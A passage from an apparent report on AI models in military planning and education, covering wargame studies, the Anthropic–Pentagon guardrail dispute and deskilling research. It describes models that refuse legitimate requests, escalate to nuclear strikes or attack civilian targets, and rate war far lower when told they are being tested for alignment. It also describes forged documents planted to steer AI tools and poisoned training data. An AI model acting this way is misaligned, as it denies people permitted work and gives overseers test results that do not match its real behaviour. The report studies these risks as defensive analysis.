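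Payne also found that the models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. The same rules make this less surprising, since conceding offers little benefit in a game where the less aggressive side loses ground. Still, the rules did not force the models to escalate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost every one it played against the other models.

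GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won 75% of its games with deadlines against other models. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Even so, a staff that has tested a planning tool only on questions without a time limit should test it again with one in the prompt.

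Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude, which never reached all-out war, was largely luck. This argument is persuasive because two random events are too few to rank models by.

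The games also show that a sensible warning in a model's reasoning can have little effect on its decision. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and then chose to threaten a strategic nuclear attack. Even when a model discusses a risk thoughtfully, an officer should check whether its recommendation takes that risk into account.

### Civilian targets and regional bias

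Drinkall's simulations covered how models choose targets, a more ordinary military problem. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90.

Those attacks were a small share of the models' actions. If each of the six countries took three actions on each of the 14 turns, Llama's civilian attacks made up about 1.4% of the 252 actions in a simulation. Random choices from the 30 available actions would have produced about 42 civilian attacks, so the models mostly avoided them. But a lawful plan contains none, and an officer who has approved 70 acceptable targets in a row may not look closely at the next one.

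Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each attack on a civilian or dual-use target would kill. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per attack in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough, since each is the average of three historical attacks, but the rise suggests that a long planning session needs as much checking at the end as at the beginning.

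The study found little evidence of regional bias. The number of attacks on civilian targets did not differ significantly between wars set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe and the Middle East. Attacks on dual-use targets did differ in a few cases. Gemini, for example, attacked 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. The study ran only ten simulations per model in each region, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

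Naming a country had a clearer effect in the benchmark. Models advising North Korea chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries really do have different nuclear policies, and some of the models' answers referred to them. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. An intelligence officer who uses a model to predict what an enemy will do should find out whether the prediction rests on current evidence or on the country's reputation. Replacing the name with "State B" and asking again is a quick way to see how much the name contributes.

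Experiments from 2024 also found that models escalated, and in one US–China wargame they could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as history. The three newer studies are ageing too, and none tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What simulations can show about advice to a commander

Simulations are a good way to find out what changes a model's choices. Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and change only the deadline or the country, which no headquarters could do in a war. Simulations can also show that two models differ so much that officers would get very different advice after a change of supplier.

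These studies cannot show what a commander would do with the advice. In Payne's and Drinkall's studies, the models made the decisions and nobody could overrule them. In the benchmark, models made recommendations, but only by choosing from a list, without a conversation or a way to request more information. When the researchers offered "none of the above" on a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others, often to attach conditions to an option on the list. A real planning tool also has its own instructions, documents and fine-tuning, so it may behave differently from the public model it is built on.

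AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that political leaders would never hand over such a decision, or even consult an AI about it. That may be true of presidents, but the staff below them already use language models for summaries and plans. Payne worries about this kind of influence. He told *New Scientist*, in a remark repeated in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, that AI may shape "the perceptions and timelines" on which leaders act.

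Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* examines real crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. It argues that in each crisis a person's judgment was sounder than the doctrine of the time, and that an AI trained on that doctrine might have recommended a launch. This is hard to test because the training data of today's models includes how those crises ended. The argument still gives officers a good reason to ask whether a recommendation fits the present situation or only the doctrine.

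A more direct experiment would give officers the same planning problem and randomly assign them a model's recommendation, a human staff officer's recommendation or no recommendation. Researchers could then measure how much each kind of advice changed the officers' plans and whether it made the plans better.

### Questioning one recommendation

Suppose that a planning tool gives a brigade staff this recommendation:

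> Choose Course of Action 2 and cross at the northern bridge at 0500. Two enemy battalions have left the north bank, and a counter-attack within 12 hours is unlikely. The bridge can carry tanks. Imagery shows four launchers near the southern bridge (confidence 91%). Overall confidence is high.

It is clear, and it may well be right. An informed officer would ask:

- Which report says that the battalions have left, how old is it, and does it say "have left" or "may have left"?
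- Who measured what the bridge can carry, and did the tool find that figure in a document or produce it without one?
- How many recent launcher detections with similar scores in this area turned out to be real? Could these four be decoys, put there to push the brigade north?
- What is the 12-hour forecast based on, and what would we expect to see in the next few hours if it were wrong?
- Does "high" refer to anything that someone has measured?
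- Does the tool still choose the northern bridge if we run it five times, list the courses of action in a different order and leave out which one the commander prefers?
- Which options did nobody give it, such as waiting a day or crossing somewhere else?

A staff with only ten minutes should first check whether the bridge can carry tanks. An engineer may be able to answer that with one call, and if the bridge cannot, the staff needs a different plan regardless of the other answers.

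## How do guardrails and manipulation change the advice an officer receives?

A planning tool may leave out a good course of action because it lacks the right reports or because somebody has limited what it will suggest. Such a limit, called a guardrail, is built into the model or its terms of use and makes it refuse or redirect some requests, or soften its answers. An enemy can also change the advice by planting false evidence, and officers can change it by how they word their questions.

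### Where the limits come from

Much of what the public knows about guardrails on military AI comes from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the limits on the commercial version of Claude and on Claude Gov, a version for national-security users.

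Some limits come from training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and users cannot undo that training through a menu setting. Other limits come from filters, which are separate programs that check activity as it happens. A filter can sometimes intervene on the commercial version, but on Claude Gov it only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see, and does not affect the answer.

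Anthropic's contractual usage terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. An officer could therefore break them without seeing a warning on the screen.

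Whoever deploys the model can add their own instructions, usually in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question. A headquarters might instruct its tool to recommend only actions that the commander can approve alone. This may be sensible, but a major who never sees the instruction won't know why the tool recommends only modest plans.

| Source of the limit | Who sets it | What an officer may notice | When it can change |
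|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | A refusal, a cautious tone or a missing option | When a new model replaces the old one |
| Filter | Developer or host | A blocked or interrupted answer | Whenever someone updates the filter |
| System prompt | Contractor or command running the tool | Missing options, or a lean towards one kind of plan | Whenever someone edits the text |
| Usage terms | Developer and customer | Often nothing, unless someone adds a filter or instruction to match | When the contract changes |

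### Refusals, softened options and omissions

Suppose a staff asks three AI models for ways to stop an enemy column on a mountain road. The first replies that it cannot help plan attacks. The second lists an artillery strike last, calls it "disrupting movement" and mostly describes its risks. The third suggests roadblocks, jamming and a delaying force, but not artillery.

The staff can respond to the refusal by asking someone else, and they can argue about the softened option because it is still on the page. The omission is the hardest to notice because three well-written options look like a complete list. An officer can overlook the missing option for the same reason an analyst overlooks a vehicle the software did not mark.

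Most known complaints about Claude concern refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, says the appeals court record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. These cases are a poor guide to how often models omit things, because users notice and report refusals, while someone who gets three options instead of four doesn't know that one is missing.

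The staff's best protection is to write a short list of options before reading the model's. If artillery is on their list but not on the model's, they can ask about it directly. If the model then discusses artillery in detail, it probably missed the option or ranked it low, while a refusal or a vague answer suggests that a guardrail excluded it.

An officer can't determine whether a strike is lawful from whether a model helps or refuses. A model may refuse a lawful request because it resembles a dangerous one, and it may help with an unlawful request, as the attacks on civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations showed.

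### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025 and signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million that July. In the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

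On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. It refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from the department's systems.

Anthropic's main argument, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made to the Pentagon, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

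The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how the military uses the tool, and whether a commander can rely on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California court noted that the record did not explain the executive's concern, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the Pentagon's case more generally, arguing that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

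Claude may not be ready to select targets on its own, as one side argues, and it may still be the government's job to make that judgement, as the other side argues. The courts had to decide a narrower question, whether the government could respond as it did.

Courts applying different laws have reached different conclusions about the government's treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

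The law behind the second designation covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading could turn any supplier that enforces an unwelcome restriction into a security risk.

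In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. As of 5 December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

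The second designation therefore still stands. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be broader limits than the two restrictions at issue in court.

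### Limits that change with the version

The part of the dispute about Anthropic's control over deployed models is especially useful for officers. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, but the evidence in California indicated that once the Pentagon has a model on its systems, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

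The appeals court was still concerned about the next version of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as writing that armed forces cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", and each new model comes with whatever limits its developer has trained into it. The concern is sound, but it applies to every supplier. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

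An officer who takes over an AI tool should therefore find out which model and version it uses, who wrote its system prompt, what the contract forbids and whom to call if it refuses a legitimate request. The CDC's problem arose simply because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix it. An officer who knows only the brand name could easily make the same mistake.

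A new Claude model replaces the old one completely, so an update can change many answers at once. Hegseth's 30-day rule could make updates frequent. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it, but they cannot try every question a brigade might ask. A staff could save 20 questions from its own work along with the model's answers, then ask the same questions after each update and compare the answers.

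The staff should look for refusals that have stopped as well as new ones. If the old model always refused targets near a hospital, officers may have come to assume that no refusal meant no hospital nearby. That assumption becomes dangerous when the supplier removes the limit, or when the unit switches to a supplier whose model never had it.

### Do models behave the same way when tested?

Saved questions are useful only if the model answers them as it would answer real ones. Chupilkin (2026) found in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* that a single sentence about testing changed models' judgements.

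Chupilkin told 20 models from 13 developers to act as the leader of a country and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high forecasts for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each scenario ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the exercise with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, bringing the total to 12,800 ratings.

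The average fell from 20.7 without the sentence to 7.3 with it, and every model's average went down. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest drop, at 5.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the largest, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which forecasts most affected the models' ratings. The table shows how far a model's rating moved when a forecast changed from low to high, in standard deviations of that model's ratings under the same condition.

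| Forecast | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence but only eight with it. With the sentence, civilian victims mattered most for the other 12. The main change was that the reasons for going to war counted for less. The effect of civilian victims rose only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be random variation, so the result doesn't show that the models became more concerned about civilians.

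Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence mentions both a test and human values, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The models may have treated it as an instruction to give more humane answers, as many people would if reminded of human values before being asked about a war. A third group of prompts that mentioned values but not a test would help settle this.

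Either explanation is a problem for anyone who approves models for military use. If a test's wording reveals what the testers hope to see, the model may give better answers in the test than in the field. Testers should include questions that look like ordinary staff work and compare the answers with those from an announced test. The scenarios were also very simple, so a low score in this experiment does not show that a model is safe for military planning.

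### How easily instructions shift the advice

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) deliberately changed a model's choices. They ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries that chose from 27 actions each day. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for actions such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran the game ten times for each setting.

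The researchers first varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. It fell to 3.96 at 0.5 and to 3.33 at 0.01. They then reset the temperature to 1 and added one of three texts, each under 50 words, to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Added text | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
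| Summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | −8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted enemy reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Giving the model background knowledge had much less effect than telling it what to aim for. Without any added text, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. The countries took no nuclear actions when the model was given the de-escalation instruction.

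Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can control the problem at no cost. Their results support part of this conclusion, but they tested only one model, which was small even at the time. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country could have scored very well by giving in to every demand. Lowering the temperature also makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good.

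If 50 words can make a model much more cautious, another 50 might make it more aggressive, although Elbaum and Panter did not test this. A de-escalation instruction is also a guardrail, and it may remove a forceful option that the commander would have wanted to see and reject personally. Staffs can attach the system prompt and settings to any plan that a model helped write, so that readers can see what the model was told to prefer.

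### False evidence and leading questions

An enemy can influence the advice without access to the system prompt. Armies have long used dummy tanks and false radio traffic, and the same tricks can fool a model that combines many sensors. Several sensors may agree because the enemy built the decoy to fool all of them.

A newer problem is that an enemy can plant a forged report in the collection a tool searches, and the tool may include it in a summary next to genuine ones. A planted document may also contain text written to influence the software rather than its human readers. The summary may also hide how few original sources it draws on. If a withdrawal is as likely as not, and a report of one is three times as likely when the enemy is leaving as when it is staying, three independent reports raise the probability of a withdrawal to 96%. If all three repeat the same intercepted message, they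 count as one report and the probability is only 75%. If the enemy wanted the staff to intercept that message, it may be no evidence of a withdrawal.

Corrupted training data is the hardest of these to detect from a headquarters. If someone has tampered with the examples a classifier learned from, it may work well in general but fail on one type of vehicle or marking. A single answer will not reveal this, so the people who buy and test the system have to check where the data came from and try the model on images the developer has never seen. Officers can help by recording mistakes, because five similar errors in different units may form a pattern that no single unit would notice.

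Some warning signs apply to all three kinds of deception:

- The recommendation depends on one new source that arrived shortly before the decision.
- All the evidence points towards what the enemy would most like the unit to do.
- A document contains instructions to an AI tool, which an ordinary report has no reason to include.
- The advice changes completely when the staff removes one report and asks again.

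None of these proves deception, since real intelligence often arrives late and from one source. They are reasons to find the original report and look for evidence the enemy would have found difficult to fake, such as a patrol's direct observation. A suspicious document should go to the security staff, because deleting it would destroy the evidence.

Officers can bias a model's answers without any enemy interference. Besides revealing which plan they prefer, they can build an assumption into the question. Asked "How quickly will the enemy withdraw?", a model may estimate a number of hours and omit the possibility of a counter-attack, which it could raise if asked "What might the enemy do next?" A request for "strike options" will probably produce a list of strikes, even if the best choice is to wait. The missing options look just like ones withheld by a guardrail, so the staff may blame the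 developer for a limit they set themselves. The quickest way to check whether the wording is responsible is to ask again in neutral words.

### Does teaching officers about guardrails do harm?

Teaching any of this has risks. Officers who learn that a model may be hiding options could start to distrust everything it produces. They might also learn to get around limits that exist for good reasons.

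The first worry has some indirect support. Dobos and colleagues suspected that their warning about wrong labels led some Australian cadets to ignore correct ones too. A lecture that says only that companies secretly shape the answers could have a similar effect. It would also be misleading, since most planning questions probably don't trigger a guardrail.

Officers will run into guardrails whether or not a college mentions them. Those who have never heard of them may take a refusal as a legal ruling or a short list as a complete one, and may be more likely to lose trust in the tool altogether the first time it refuses something routine. No experiment has compared officers who know about guardrails with officers who do not, so this is a judgement. But ignorance looks more dangerous than any distrust that teaching might cause, because it leaves officers unable to notice an omission. Teaching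 them about particular limits, and how to check for them, should cause less general distrust than a vague warning.

The danger of misuse depends on what the course teaches officers to do after a refusal. A medical planner who truthfully explains that a question about nerve agents is for treating casualties gives the model information it needs. An officer who invents a harmless purpose to get a forbidden answer is evading a control, and may be breaking the contract or the law. Colleges can teach officers to explain their real purpose and prohibit them from inventing one, without teaching them how to evade controls. If the model still refuses after an honest explanation, the officer should do the task another way and report the problem to whoever runs the tool.

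## Does using AI in class weaken the judgement it is meant to sharpen?

An officer whose AI model refuses a legitimate request has to do the task another way, possibly unaided. Someone who has never worked unaided will struggle. Since 2025, teachers at American military colleges have argued publicly about how to prevent this. Some want students to use AI in every course from the first day, and others want them to read, write and reason without it first. Both sides expect graduates to work with AI. They disagree mainly about when students should start using it and how a college can find out what they can do alone.

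### The case for using AI throughout

In *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, argues that it is senseless to tell war-college students to put AI aside until they have learned to work without it. He points out that every student is close to 40 or older, and that they can already read and write and know that chatbots make things up. Almost all of them have worked without AI for their entire careers. He expects them to ignore the instruction.

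Lacey gave his own students about four hours of teaching on the main chatbots and on NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user supplies. The students then used AI to summarise readings, find weaknesses in their understanding of a discussion, and check his claims during class. One student built a chain of agents that followed the news and proposed changes to American strategy documents. Other agents, imitating Trump, Hegseth and the secretary of state, then commented on the proposals.

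Lacey defines critical thinking as questioning assumptions, and accepts that this requires a large body of knowledge to test them against. He thinks AI can build that knowledge faster than seminars can. In his plan, AI would teach the basics for two hours a day, several days a week, and students would move on from a module only after showing basic proficiency in it. Teachers would become coaches, and the rest of the day would go to history, planning exercises, wargames and research.

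His evidence is thin. Several students told him that AI had deepened their thinking, but they were writing to the teacher who had introduced them to the tools. His model for the two-hour lessons is the Alpha School in Austin, a grade school that attracts children from wealthy homes, so its high test scores do not show how much the AI contributed. He also cites a Harvard experiment with AI tutors, which is better evidence, but it found less than he reports.

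### The case for reasoning without it first

In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) argues that he and Lacey can use AI well only because they bring decades of knowledge to it. Woessner, a dean at the National Defense University who used to teach at the Army War College, fears that students who let a chatbot do their reading and writing will never acquire the knowledge they need to question it. When he taught statistics, he made students work out regressions with a simple calculator so that they understood what the software was doing.

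He would allow AI but set regular checkpoints at which students work without it, such as handwritten exams, multiple-choice tests, discussions and oral exams. In other classes, students would use AI and then examine its answer as they would a classmate's, asking what it left out and which values it assumed. He would also have students put ethical dilemmas to several models, to show them how developers influence the answers. He gives a good example from his own work, when ChatGPT stopped proofreading his article at a passing reference to Israel's war with Hamas.

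At the Army War College, Woessner noticed that students readily challenged one another but showed "a strange type of deference" to AI. Lacey replies that nobody is surrendering their judgement, because every student knows that AI is fallible. Both report impressions from their own classrooms. Lacey's inference is weaker, because an officer may know that a tool makes mistakes and still not look for them.

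Woessner's main example of a misleading chatbot is less convincing. In a discussion of the atomic bombing of Japan, ChatGPT's answer was that a country must obey the Geneva Convention even if its enemy commits atrocities. Woessner argued from the treaty's text until ChatGPT changed its answer, and he doubts that students could have done the same. But the first answer was defensible. The Red Cross's study of customary law lists as a rule that the duty to respect the laws of war does not depend on reciprocity, and Woessner acknowledges that some scholars take this view. His arguments may have replaced a sound answer with a worse one. A confident student who knows little law could do that too, and might take the changed answer as proof of being right.

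Lacey's and Woessner's plans are more similar than their language suggests. Lacey would require students to pass a test on each module before advancing. He does not say whether they would take these tests without AI, but if they did, the tests would be the checkpoints that Woessner wants.

### Colleges as AI laboratories

In August 2025 Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, proposed in War on the Rocks that senior colleges become AI laboratories. Students and teachers would work on current operational problems, and the colleges would record their methods and use the best work to refine military AI models. He says these models will otherwise contain more information about celebrities than about Clausewitz. The colleges would probably become smaller and more selective, and some students would fail to show basic expertise.

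Lacey likes the idea but asks when the students would learn enough to do useful research, since a year spent on narrow problems leaves little time for a broad education. Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, object that small elite laboratories would not prepare the rest of the force. Another problem is that student plans can teach a model something new only if they contain the students' own thinking. If students draft their plans with a chatbot, the college will mostly be training models on the output of other models, so even a laboratory would need some work that students do without AI.

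In *The Next School of War*, Jensen and Tracy (2026) describe an attempt to put part of this into practice at Marine Corps University, where co-author Brigadier General Matthew Tracy is president. The university is moving towards a classified curriculum, taught in secure areas, that combines practical work, advanced wargaming and experiments with AI. Seminars on history and international relations continue, but they are no longer the main effort.

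### Can officers learn judgement without practising it?

A more philosophical argument is that an officer can become worse at deciding even while AI improves the decisions. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, base it on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. Aristotle thought that people acquire this ability by using it, just as they become brave by doing brave things. Deferring to a machine is also a habit, and a commander strengthens it by deferring every day. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, call the resulting decline in judgement moral deskilling.

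They think an officer who routinely ignores a useful AI tool may lack prudence, and they want students to practise the standard planning methods both with and without AI. Their article makes an argument but offers no measurements. They explicitly decline to judge whether AI has deskilled the Israeli officers whose targeting systems they describe.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar case in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at a glance, develops through education, experience and repeated independent decisions. They also cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the advice was demonstrably wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the modelled 8% chance that cadets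 in the West Point experiment would follow wrong AI advice. The rate probably depends heavily on the task and the people.

The practice argument is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what students should practise. Choosing between three plans that a model has drafted also takes judgement. Practice also doesn't improve people much unless they find out what they did wrong, and a model can criticise every draft a student writes, while an instructor may have time for only a few. The argument therefore supports making students decide before they see the model's answer, which still allows heavy use of AI afterwards.

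Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, expects AI to help commanders by pointing out outdated assumptions and countering groupthink. But he worries that undergraduates who rely heavily on chatbots before joining the military may become officers with "flabby thinking" who are less able to question a model's output.

Hoffman cites two studies, but both are weak evidence on this question. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, and those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The study relied on these reports and did not test participants' thinking. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at MIT, had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or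 neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This suggests that they had not absorbed the text, but it does not measure lasting harm to their reasoning.

### What happens when researchers take the AI away

To find out whether AI helps people learn, researchers have to test them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model, which was given the teachers' solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes. After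 each practice session, everyone took an exam without AI.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group. The tutor group did about as well as the books-only group.

A large improvement in practice produced no improvement in the exam, even with the better tool. Many students with the ordinary chatbot had just asked it for the answers. Those students did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Such misjudgements are a good reason not to rely on the enthusiastic notes from Lacey's class.

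GPT-4 also solved only about half of these problems correctly without the teachers' solutions, so some students may have learned its errors. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia call this "mis-skilling", a term borrowed from medicine. They distinguish it from "never-skilling", which is failing to develop a skill, and "deskilling", which is losing one. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which reduces the danger of mis-skilling but gives students even less reason to do the work themselves.

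A loss of skill could also make an officer worse at checking AI. In the earlier aircraft example, an officer who was right 77% of the time disagreed with 77 of a good aid's 100 errors. If the officer's accuracy fell by 17%, to 64%, the officer would disagree with 13 fewer errors. This is only an illustration, because marks in mathematics do not translate directly into skill at identifying aircraft.

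Working adults can also learn less when they use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make the engineers significantly faster at the task.

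The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Engineers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. Among engineers with the assistant, those who asked it to explain ideas did much better than those who had it write the code, though these groups were small and the engineers chose their own approach. The debugging result matters most for military colleges because finding a fault in code resembles finding a fault in a plan that a model wrote.

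The Harvard experiment that Lacey cites suggests instead that AI can help students learn. Greg Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, and half of the students had the tutor first (*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, 2025). Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. Lacey writes that they did so in half the time and retained twice as much in later tests, but their median time with the tutor was 49 minutes, compared with a 60-minute class. They also took the tests immediately after each lesson, so the experiment did not measure what they remembered months later. Because the tutor led them through each problem one step at a time, following solutions that the teachers had written, the result strongly supports using a carefully designed tutor but only weakly supports letting students use a general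 chatbot however they like.

### Can experienced people lose a skill?

Lacey's argument assumes that experienced adults have little to lose, but a medical study suggests that they may have more to lose than that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres for *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres began to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only for some patients.

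In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. That is six fewer patients in every 100 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. If they had merely grown dependent on AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

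The table lists the nearest military parallel to each of the four studies that tested what people could do.

| Study | People | Main result | Nearest military parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Unaided exam marks 17% lower after practice with an ordinary chatbot; about level after practice with a tutor | Cadets learning navigation or another basic skill |
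| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard students | Learned more than twice as much with a designed tutor | Officers working through new doctrine on their own |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software engineers | Unaided quiz: 50% after using AI, 67% without it | Majors learning a new planning method |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists | Unaided detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Imagery analysts who sometimes lose their software |

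These studies are only loosely comparable to officer training. All four used tasks with a right answer or something definite to find, and a military plan often has neither. The randomised experiments covered a few lessons at most, so they cannot show how using AI affects an officer over a 20-year career. They also used AI that is now well out of date.

A more serious gap for colleges that want officers to question AI is that the researchers measured what people could do alone, and none of them measured how well people caught a machine's mistakes. Being able to do the work alone probably helps people catch those mistakes, and the debugging result supports this, but it remains an assumption. A staff college could test it by randomly assigning some seminars to write their first three plans unaided and others to write them with AI. Every student would then write one plan alone and look for the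 errors in another drafted by a model.

### The Air Force Academy's staged plan

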